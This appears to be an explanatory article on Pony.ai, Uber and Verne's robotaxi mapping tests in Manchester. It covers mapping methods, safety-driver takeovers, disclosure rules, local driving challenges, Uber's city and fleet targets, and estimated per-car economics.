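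### Is a service planned?

The companies clearly hope to run a taxi service in Manchester, because mapping a city is expensive and has little other use to them. They have said different things about it in different announcements.

Browning reported that Pony wrote of plans to "begin trials for self-driving vehicles under the UK's leading AV regulations" in London. Pony's comment on Manchester was only that "the region presents an exciting opportunity for robotaxis". Browning notes that the companies haven't said whether they will use the government's pilot scheme in Manchester.

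Pony made a bolder claim in Chinese. Sia, citing a post on the Chinese messaging service WeChat, describes London and Manchester as part of the plan for more than 2,000 robotaxis in five European cities. The timing of the announcements had suggested this, and the post supports it. Two of the five cities remain unnamed. In August the companies had promised to publish rollout schedules in stages, according to Gasgoo's *Pony.ai, Uber Expand Partnership*, but the Manchester announcement did not include one.

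A Pony manager told 人民網 that the company was using its commercial experience in China to shorten the time it needs in each new city. This suggests that Pony is in a hurry, but it doesn't give a date. Uber had already said in 2025 that it was "ready to go" with driverless taxis in Britain, according to the BBC's *UK driverless cars coming in 2027*.

Uber has little to do in Manchester for now because there are no passengers for it to find. Pony and Verne presumably do the daily work, although the October reports don't say which of them employs the safety drivers.

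### How to map a city

The cars are recording Manchester's streets with safety drivers at the wheel. The announcements don't explain how Pony turns the recordings into a map, but the usual method is well known.

A car drives each street several times, and software joins millions of its lidar measurements into a three-dimensional model. This requires the car's exact position at each moment. Satellite positioning is too imprecise. The car's motion sensors supplement it, but their small errors add up.

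Say a car drives a 1,200-metre loop around a few city blocks and stops where it started, but its motion sensors place it 60 cm away. The software matches the lamp posts and building corners to those recorded at the start, which shows that the 60 cm is an error. It then spreads the correction around the loop, at about 5 cm for every 100 metres. Real software does this for thousands of overlapping loops at once.

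The next step is to remove temporary objects from the map. A bus that appears in one recording but not in the next two is easy to delete. A builder's skip left outside a house for three weeks is harder because it looks as permanent as a wall.

Software and human workers then interpret what the car recorded and add details to the map, such as where each lane goes, where cars must stop and which traffic light applies to which lane. Mistakes here can be worse than placing a kerb a few centimetres out. If the map links a lane to the wrong signal, the car could drive through a red light even when it has located itself exactly.

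Engineers can check the map by making new recordings and testing whether the software can still work out the car's position from them. They can also compare the map's speed limits and turning bans with the council's records. They then have to keep the map up to date. When roadworks move a lane, the car has to detect that the map no longer matches the street and rely on its sensors instead.

The driving itself doesn't take long. Manchester City Council looks after roughly 1,400 km of roads, so covering all of them three times in each direction would take 8,400 km of driving. A car that averages 20 km/h for six hours a day covers 120 km, so one car would need 70 working days and five cars would need 14. Pony's claim that it can enter a new city in half a month is therefore plausible for recording the roads, but not for learning to drive there.

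Wayve, which relies much less on such maps, says it has tested its technology in more than 500 cities, according to TaxiPoint. If it came to Manchester, it might save those few weeks. It would save more later because it wouldn't have to correct a detailed map each time there were roadworks.

### What engineers learn from a takeover

It isn't clear how much of the driving Pony's software is doing in Manchester so far. A person can steer the car throughout the mapping. Once the software drives, the engineers can examine every takeover by the safety driver.

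A Pony car records everything its sensors detect and what its software intends to do. If the safety driver brakes because the car seems to be approaching a stationary bus too fast, engineers can load the scene into a simulator and let the software continue without the driver's intervention.

If the simulated car hits the bus, the takeover prevented a crash, and the engineers need to find the cause. Perhaps the map put the bus stop in the wrong place, or the software recognised the bus but predicted that it was about to move off. The map error takes a few minutes to correct, but the prediction error might require more training on British buses.

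If the simulated car stops comfortably, the takeover was unnecessary, but the safety driver was still right to make it, because they had about a second to decide and couldn't see the software's plan. If a company pressed its safety drivers to take over less often, its figures would improve but its tests would be more dangerous.

Small numbers of takeovers are also easy to misread. Suppose takeovers fall 40%, from ten in one week to six in the next, over the same distance and on similar streets. Even if the software hadn't changed, the second week would have six or fewer of the 16 takeovers about 23% of the time. Pony would need a lot more driving to tell whether an update had helped.

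### What the companies haven't disclosed

The October reports omit the number of cars, a start date for passengers, and most of the other information an outsider would need to judge the tests. British law requires the companies to publish very little of this information.

| Missing information | What British rules require during the tests |
|---|---|
| Number of cars | Nothing |
| Streets and start date | No publication, though companies should talk to the police and road authorities |
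| Takeovers | No publication, though each car should record who is in control |
| Collisions | Drivers must report some of them to the police, but companies don't have to publish a list |
| Evidence that the tests are safe | Companies should publish a short safety case |
| Date for passengers | Nothing |
| Use of recordings of people | Companies must explain what they collect and why |

In the table, "should" indicates advice from the 2023 version of the government's code of practice, not a legal duty. Neither Browning nor Sia mentions a published safety case for Manchester.

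The last row is the exception. A camera that records recognisable faces and number plates collects personal data, and British data protection law requires whoever is responsible to tell people about it, usually in a privacy notice. The company must also disclose there whether it intends to send the data abroad, so the notice is the first place to check whether recordings of Manchester go to China.

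Stock market rules require Pony and Uber to tell investors about anything likely to affect their share prices, but they don't have to report a test as small as a handful of cars in Manchester.

Residents, or anyone else, could use a freedom of information request to ask Transport for Greater Manchester (TfGM) and the councils for their correspondence with Uber, Pony and Verne. The law doesn't cover the companies themselves. TfGM and the councils normally have 20 working days to reply, and they can withhold commercially sensitive material, which might include most of the useful information.

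For years, California has required companies to report how often people take over from their test cars. Those reports have a poor reputation because companies drive in different places and count takeovers differently. Publishing the number of cars, the distance they drive and every collision would avoid most of these problems at almost no cost to the companies.

### Why Manchester?

According to Sia, Pony says it chose Manchester because it resembles a typical medium-sized European city more than London does, with several centres, many short journeys and close links between the city and its suburbs. 人民網 also lists Manchester's many commuters and growing demand for ride-hailing among Pony's reasons.

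These are sensible reasons for testing outside London, but most of them apply equally to Leeds or Birmingham. The reasons Pony's Chinese publicity gave for London don't explain the choice of Manchester either. 金融界's *小马智行Robotaxi即将落地伦敦，欧洲五城2000+辆计划持续提速* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, cites London's huge market and the clear legal route that the Automated Vehicles Act provides. Manchester's market is much smaller, and the same Act applies in both cities.

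The more likely explanation for the choice of Manchester is that Verne already had a contact at Transport for Greater Manchester (TfGM). The city also has less competition than London, which The Irish Times described as a battleground for American, European and Chinese technology.

Pony also cites the "nearly 6 million journeys" that residents and visitors make in Greater Manchester every day. That is roughly two journeys for each of its about three million residents. The figure is plausible for all travel, including walking to school and driving to work, but it is a poor guide to the demand for taxis.

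Taxis and private hire cars make up about 1% of trips in England. The same share of Greater Manchester's six million daily journeys would be 60,000. The true number may be higher, because if each of the region's roughly 24,500 private hire vehicles made ten trips a day, they would make 245,000, about 4% of the total. On either estimate, people currently make at least 95% of journeys without a taxi or private hire car.

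The "several centres" in Pony's explanation distinguish Manchester from Zagreb, but they are also a problem for a driverless service. People travel between Manchester, Salford, Stockport, Bolton and other towns, each in a different council's area, and a driverless service needs the consent of every council along the way. Trips between centres are therefore the kind that Pony's first driverless cars are least likely to offer, although Pony presents them as an attraction.

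### Trams, bus lanes, rain and football

In 2025 Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, called London's roads "one of the world's busiest and most complex urban environments" (Fortune, 2025). Manchester is smaller and less crowded than London, but it has its own difficulties.

The most obvious difference is the trams. London has them only in the southern suburbs, whereas Manchester's Metrolink runs through the city centre, partly on streets shared with cars. A tram can't steer around an obstacle, and it needs about 30 metres to stop from 20 mph in normal braking, or less in an emergency. A car braking hard from that speed needs about six metres. A robotaxi could pull out in front of a tram if its software models trams as stopping like buses.

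Trams also have their own signals, which show white bars instead of coloured lights. A horizontal bar means stop and a vertical one means go. Pony's software has to recognise these signals and ignore them, since they don't apply to cars.

If a robotaxi breaks down on the tracks, a double tram carrying around 400 people may have to wait behind it. A driverless service would need a recovery crew nearby, and Verne would have to decide where to station the crew.

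Bus lanes are more of a legal problem than a technical one. On part of Oxford Road, which runs past the universities, "bus gates" keep out most traffic between 6 am and 9 pm. Buses, bicycles and black cabs can go through, but private hire cars can't. A supervised robotaxi with a private hire licence would have to take another route, like any other Uber. A driverless one would presumably have to do the same, since it wouldn't be a black cab either, unless the council changed the rules.

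Greater Manchester has also built junctions that Pony's software is unlikely to have encountered in China. Britain's first "CYCLOPS" junction opened in 2020 in Hulme, just south of the city centre. Cyclists ride around the outside on a separate track with their own signals, which is safer because it keeps them apart from turning cars. But the software has to predict that a cyclist heading towards the car at an odd angle will follow the track rather than ride into the road.

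Rain falls on around 150 days a year in Manchester, compared with about 110 in London. Raindrops on a camera lens blur the picture, and spray behind a lorry can show up on lidar as a solid object. Pony should be fairly good at driving in rain, because Guangzhou gets about twice as much rain a year as Manchester, though more of it comes in summer downpours.

Rain and darkness together may be harder. In mid-December the sun sets in Manchester before 4 pm, so the evening rush hour is entirely in the dark, and headlights reflecting off wet roads hide the lane markings. The tests began in autumn, a good time to record these conditions.

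Football crowds would test both the software and the business. Old Trafford, Manchester United's ground, holds about 74,000 people. On match days the road beside it closes to traffic, even if a map shows it as open, and police officers direct cars by hand. A safety driver can follow an officer's signals, but a driverless car would have to recognise them or get help from a remote assistant.

If 1% of the crowd wanted an Uber after the final whistle and travelled in pairs, they would need 370 cars. A pilot fleet of 20 could take about one pair in 18 on its first trip, and would then have to drive back through the traffic to collect more. There are thousands of human drivers, though they face the same traffic.

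### Reactions in Greater Manchester

TfGM confirmed in October that it had received no applications to operate driverless taxis, Browning reported. This doesn't rule out an application, because one would go to DVSA, the national agency that handles permits, but TfGM would probably have heard about it.

Greater Manchester also has a new mayor. On 31 July, Bev Craig won the election to succeed Andy Burnham with 66.3% of the final vote (Xinhua, *British Labour's Bev Craig elected Greater Manchester mayor*, 2026). Turnout was 25% (Lawless, *Labour's Bev Craig is elected Greater Manchester mayor to succeed Andy Burnham*, 2026).

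Craig doesn't appear to have taken a public position on robotaxis. She can't block a driverless taxi service herself, but a service in the city centre would need the consent of Manchester City Council, which she used to lead. She knows the people who would make that decision, and they would probably ask her opinion.

None of the ten councils appears to have commented publicly on the tests either. They may be waiting for an application to decide on.

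Local taxi drivers had other worries before the tests. In spring 2025 Burnham met taxi trade representatives to discuss private hire cars from outside the area, money for cleaner black cabs, the cost of running a taxi and an approaching emissions deadline, but robotaxis were not among the topics listed in Bolton Council's *The Mayor's roundtable with trade representatives* (2025). That summer a review of the trade looked for ways to persuade more drivers to get their licences locally, according to Bolton Council's *Greater Manchester Clean Air Plan update August 2025* (2025).

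The tests make one of these older problems harder. A new electric black cab costs around £70,000, and most drivers who buy one have to borrow. A driver who takes out a seven-year loan at the end of 2026 will be repaying it until 2033. By then, robotaxis could have taken much of the city-centre work, or they could still be rare and struggling with trams. Purchase grants would reduce the driver's loss if robotaxis took that work, but councils would be paying for cabs that might not earn enough to cover their cost.

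The strongest union opposition so far has been about London. The App Drivers & Couriers Union called on Burnham to stop the trials and accused American technology firms of using Londoners as "guinea pigs", Morning Star reported. No drivers' group in Greater Manchester appears to have made a similar demand about Pony's cars.

### Was Manchester first?

Browning describes Manchester as the first British city outside London where a company has announced robotaxi tests as part of plans for a taxi service. This is probably true, but only because the claim is so carefully qualified.

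Wayve had already tested a self-driving car in Manchester in 2021, as well as in Cambridge, Coventry, Leeds and Liverpool. Endeavour, a government-backed project, tested self-driving Ford Mondeos in Oxford in 2020 and in Birmingham in 2021. The project aimed to learn how to introduce automated passenger services, so its tests were close to robotaxi tests, but no company was planning to open a taxi business with the cars in those cities.

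Self-driving buses are further ahead than Pony's cars in Manchester, which do not carry passengers. Browning notes that the Cambridge Connector already carries passengers on public roads, with safety drivers on board.

Greater Manchester has also had earlier trials. In 2018 a project called Synergy planned to run self-driving sports cars in convoy between Stockport station and Manchester Airport. In March 2019 Stagecoach, which later ran the self-driving buses in Scotland, demonstrated a full-size self-driving bus at its depot in Sharston, in south Manchester. The bus was meant to park, refuel and go through the wash inside the depot without a driver.

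## Uber's goal of 15 cities by the end of 2026

Uber wants autonomous rides on its app in 15 cities by the end of 2026. Manchester almost certainly won't be one of them, because the cars there carry no passengers. At least nine other cities had rides by early December, which left Uber up to six short of its goal.

### From 10 cities to 15

Uber initially set a lower target, telling investors in November 2025 that it expected to be live in "at least 10 cities by the end of 2026", TipRanks reported. It had already launched in Abu Dhabi, Atlanta, Austin and Riyadh. It named Arlington, Dallas, Dubai, London, Los Angeles, Munich and the San Francisco Bay Area as launch locations for 2026 and 2027, and promised many more.

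By April, Uber was aiming for at least 15 cities, about half of them in the United States, according to S&P Global (2026). The new cities included Hong Kong, Houston, Madrid, Zurich, Tokyo and Zagreb. Uber repeated the target in August, when it was live in seven cities and planned to add eight by the end of the year, according to *Uber Q2* (2026) from the news agency ANI.

The target is easier to meet than it sounds because cities with supervised rides count. In Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said the company tracks launches "both with vehicle operators and then without vehicle operators". He didn't mention a minimum number of cars, so a city with five supervised cars would apparently count as much as one with 200 driverless cars.

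| City | Partner | Start on Uber's app | Anyone in the driving seat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi | WeRide | December 2024 | Not in some cars since November 2025 |
| Austin | Waymo | March 2025 | No |
| Atlanta | Waymo | June 2025 | No |
| Riyadh | WeRide | October 2025 | Yes, at launch |
| Dallas | Avride | December 2025 | Yes, at launch |
| Dubai | WeRide | December 2025 | Yes, at launch |
| Arlington | May Mobility | Probably by August 2026 | Yes, at launch |
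| Zagreb | Pony and Verne | August 2026 | Yes, on public rides |
| London | Wayve | September 2026 | Yes |
| San Francisco Bay Area | Nuro and Lucid | Due by the end of 2026 | Unclear |
| Las Vegas | Zoox | Due by the end of 2026 | No, Zoox's vehicle has no driving seat |
| Tokyo | Wayve and Nissan | Due by the end of 2026 | Probably |

Khosrowshahi didn't name the seven cities that were live in August. They were most likely the first seven in the table, since he listed Zagreb and London among the launches still to come. The December total would be higher than nine if rides have also begun in the Bay Area, Las Vegas or Tokyo.

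Those three would bring Uber to 12 cities, three short of its goal. Khosrowshahi spoke of "potentially more" launches, and Uber's plans have included Hong Kong, Houston, Los Angeles, Madrid, Munich and Zurich. Uber will probably miss the target, because three of these cities would also have to open in December.

Missing the goal by a few cities wouldn't mean much, because Dallas and Arlington count as two cities despite being about 20 miles apart in the same metropolitan area. It matters more that Uber's app definitely offers rides with nobody in the driving seat in only three of the nine cities, and that Waymo supplies the cars in two of those.

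Manchester does not appear in any of these lists. Khosrowshahi said "potentially more" right after he mentioned Pony and Verne in Zagreb, so he may have had another city in mind for them. If that city was Manchester, the partners would have to start selling supervised rides there within weeks, and they haven't set a date.

Khosrowshahi expects Uber to offer cars using Nvidia's technology in Los Angeles and San Francisco in 2027 and in 28 cities by 2028. He also expects the American carmaker Rivian, which is developing both a car and its driving software, to join the app in 2028, perhaps in San Francisco and Miami.

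### Are there 700 cars already?

Uber's third-quarter results, published on 4 November 2026, also gave a fleet target. Khosrowshahi expected about 700 fully autonomous vehicles on Uber's platform by the end of the year and more than 2,000 "d'ici 2027" ("by 2027"), as quoted in French in ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026).

Khosrowshahi's figure of 700 vehicles is clearly a forecast, and the Morningstar analyst Szumski (2026), in *Uber Earnings*, also gives 700 as the number Uber expects by the end of the year. Some reports treated it as the current fleet. Trader-Zeitung's *Kommerzielle Skalierung* (2026) describes Uber as expanding from around 700 vehicles, which reads as if they were already on the road. On the August call, Khosrowshahi said only that the numbers were small.

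Trader-Zeitung is probably right, though, that the deadline for the larger fleet is the end of 2027. If "by 2027" meant the start of that year, Uber would need to add 1,300 cars in one day.

Seven hundred cars across 15 cities would average about 47 per city. If each car gave 25 rides a day, the fleet would provide roughly 120,000 rides a week. Uber handles about 300 million trips a week, including deliveries, so robotaxis would account for about 0.04% of them.

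If Uber expects a little over 2,000 autonomous cars from all its partners worldwide by the end of 2027, most of the 2,000 Pony cars planned for Europe will have to come later. Manchester is unlikely to get hundreds of them before 2028.

Other figures for Uber's plans are much bigger. S&P Global reported in April that Uber intended to have 100,000 autonomous vehicles by 2027. But in its original announcement with Nvidia, in October 2025, Uber said only that it would start expanding towards that number in 2027. In August, Uber's finance chief, Balaji Krishnamurthy, mentioned commitments for about 120,000 vehicles over the next few years. The November forecast is the best guide to what will be on the road soon.

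### Who buys the cars and who pays when they stand still

Uber's arrangements with its partners vary, and in 2025 Khosrowshahi described three. Uber can pay a fixed rate for a partner's cars and keep the fares, or it can split each fare with the partner. In the third, Uber or an investor owns the cars and Uber pays for the driving software.

On a slow day, when a car gets, say, 10 rides instead of 25, Uber loses money if it has promised a fixed daily payment. If the companies split the fares, the car's owner takes most of the loss, because the car costs almost as much idle as it does working. If Uber owns the car, it bears that cost, though a software fee charged by the mile would fall.

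Uber, Pony and Verne have not disclosed which arrangement they use in Zagreb or plan to use in Manchester, or how they split fares. Verne owns the Zagreb cars, so it probably carries much of the risk there unless Uber guarantees it a minimum income.

Uber is also spending its own money. Krishnamurthy told investors it planned to invest $10 billion over several years. Some of this buys stakes in software developers, usually with payments tied to milestones. He said that for every dollar Uber had invested, its partners had raised another $2.50 from others. The rest of the $10 billion supports fleet operations, property and orders from carmakers. In Dubai, for example, Uber has committed $50 million to bring driverless rides to three more districts by 2027, according to The National's *Uber commits $50m to expand autonomous vehicle services across Dubai by 2027* (2026).

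This differs greatly from Uber's original business, which was attractive because drivers bring their own cars. Szumski thinks partnerships in which Uber doesn't own the cars would be best for its shareholders, but that Uber is increasingly likely to have to finance some itself. Krishnamurthy wants outside investors to pay for many of the cars, and those investors will want some assurance that the cars will stay busy.

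Ordering cars also exposes Uber to its suppliers' problems. An analyst on the August call asked whether the American carmaker Lucid could deliver the cars Uber had ordered, given recent news about the company. Khosrowshahi said he was confident in the programme and that Lucid's new chief executive was taking tough but necessary steps.

### One car's day in Guangzhou and Manchester

Pony says its cars cover their own costs in Guangzhou and Shenzhen. It hasn't published a full breakdown, but it has released enough figures to roughly check the claim.

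In November 2025 Pony said that a seventh-generation car in Guangzhou averaged 23 orders and 299 yuan (about £32) in net revenue a day. That is about £1.40 a ride. The table compares this with a driverless car in Manchester that gets 25 rides a day, which is the low end of the range Uber gives for its partners' cars.

| Per car per day | Guangzhou | Manchester |
|---|---|---|
| Rides | 23 | 25 |
| Income after VAT and Uber's share | £32 | £167 |
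| Car | £11 | £20 |
| Electricity | £4 | £12 |
| Remote assistance | £5 | £14 |
| Cleaning, repairs and depot | £5 | £40 |
| Insurance | £2 | £10 |
| Left over | £5 | £71 |

Many of these numbers are guesses, and the main assumptions are:

- The Guangzhou car costs 230,000 yuan, the most Pony expects to pay for its 2027 model, and lasts six years.
- The Manchester car costs £44,000 and also lasts six years. This is more than Pony's Chinese price but less than the $70,000 to $80,000 that Khosrowshahi gave for Lucid's car.
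- A ride in Manchester costs £10 including 20% VAT, and Uber keeps a fifth of what remains after tax.
- One remote assistant covers 30 cars in both cities, and one depot worker covers 20 cars in Manchester. Each costs £18 an hour in Manchester, day and night.
- The Manchester car uses 48 kWh a day at 25p each.

Pony's claim barely holds. If the Guangzhou car lasted four years instead of six, it would lose about £1 a day. The calculation also uses the price of a car Pony doesn't expect to have until 2027, so today's margin is probably thinner, unless income per car has risen since last November.

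The bigger problem is that "covering its own costs" excludes research and development. In the third quarter of 2026, Pony spent about $236 a day on research and development for every car in its fleet. At a surplus of £5 per car per day, it would need roughly 100,000 cars to pay for that research, and it has fewer than 3,000.

Manchester looks much better on paper because the car earns about five times as much, although wages are higher. That gives a Chinese company with inexpensive cars a good reason to want European customers. But the £71 has to cover interest, Verne's management, map updates and whatever Pony charges for its software before there is any profit.

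It also depends on the car being busy. Most costs stay the same however many rides the car gives, and it would need about 14 a day to break even before those extra expenses. Zagreb's entire fleet averaged about 27 rides a day in its first six months, roughly what Uber expects from one car.

Price is another problem, because many people would need a discount to choose a robotaxi over an ordinary Uber, at least once the novelty had worn off. If the fare were £8 instead of £10, the surplus would fall from £71 to about £37. Human drivers also have a tax advantage, since a self-employed driver who takes in less than £90,000 a year doesn't have to charge VAT. A robotaxi company of any significant size would have to charge it on the full fare.

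A safety driver would turn the £71 daily surplus into a £185 loss, because staffing the car for 16 hours at £16 an hour would cost £256. Twenty supervised cars would lose about £1.35 million a year. The partners might accept that as a cost of testing, but they have no reason to run hundreds of supervised cars in Manchester.

### Do robotaxi companies need Uber?

Uber argues that many companies will make good driving systems but few will have enough customers to keep their cars busy. Khosrowshahi compares these companies to AI model developers, among which several strong competitors have emerged instead of a single winner. He says that daily rides per car on Uber's app are often in the mid-20s to low 30s because the demand is already there.

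Uber can also use human drivers to meet peaks in demand. Say people in a city want 1,000 rides an hour on Saturday night and 200 an hour on a weekday morning, and each car can complete two an hour. A company that relied on robotaxis alone would need 500 on Saturday night, and 400 of them would sit idle on the weekday morning. Uber could run 100 robotaxis all week and leave the other 800 Saturday rides each hour to its drivers.

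This is a good argument, but a company with its own app doesn't have to serve everyone on Saturday. It could run 100 cars, keep them busy all week, and let the remaining customers use Uber. Uber would then be left with the peaks, the hardest part of the business to staff.

Waymo, for example, can manage without Uber. It built its own customer base in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, and Szumski notes that it has increasingly entered new American cities alone. Asked in August about reports of strain between the companies, Khosrowshahi called Waymo "a very, very important partner" and said he believed the service in Austin and Atlanta would continue next year. He also said Uber didn't want to depend on one partner. If Waymo left, Uber would lose driverless service in Austin and Atlanta, the two cities where that service is most established.

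Khosrowshahi's best evidence is that Uber is growing in cities where it competes with Waymo's robotaxis. Its trip growth in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix sped up between the first and second quarters of 2026, and he said its position in those markets was stronger than a year earlier.

But on the same call, Krishnamurthy attributed some of that growth to savings on insurance. Uber was putting the savings back into the market, especially in California, where he saw "a very clear inflection in growth". Two of the three cities are in California. Uber may be keeping up with Waymo partly because it has had extra money to spend there, and the growth figures don't show how much that spending contributed.

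Khosrowshahi also compared Uber to Google, which started late with AI search but did well because so many people already used Google. The comparison leaves out that Google had its own AI models, whereas Uber no longer has its own driving system.

Uber is also trying to make itself useful by collecting training data for all its partners. Its AV Labs unit is putting hundreds of cars with robotaxi-grade sensors on the road to do this. The data could save smaller developers a lot of driving, since each would otherwise have to find the same rare situations separately. It would also help more of them catch up with Waymo, and Uber can negotiate more easily as driving systems become more interchangeable.

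The $10 billion programme may suggest that developers don't badly need Uber's customers, since it's not obvious why Uber would otherwise have to pay so much to bring developers in. But many of these companies have a working car and very little money, and investing early could get Uber better terms than it would get later. It will take a few years of contracts to tell which explanation is right.

Uber has time, because most of its business is outside the places robotaxis serve. Krishnamurthy said the 20 largest American cities produce only 30% of Uber's US gross bookings and 25% of its US profits. But Szumski sees a risk in countries that have too few drivers, partly because of high fuel prices. If the shortage lasts, Uber could have to bring in autonomous cars before they make financial sense. This is less of a worry in Greater Manchester, which has plenty of drivers.

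How much Pony and Verne need Uber in Manchester depends on the size of the fleet. Twenty cars doing 25 rides each per day would need only 500 daily bookings, and Verne could plausibly find those through its own app with some advertising and cheap fares. Five hundred cars would need 12,500 bookings a day, which would be much harder to find without Uber.
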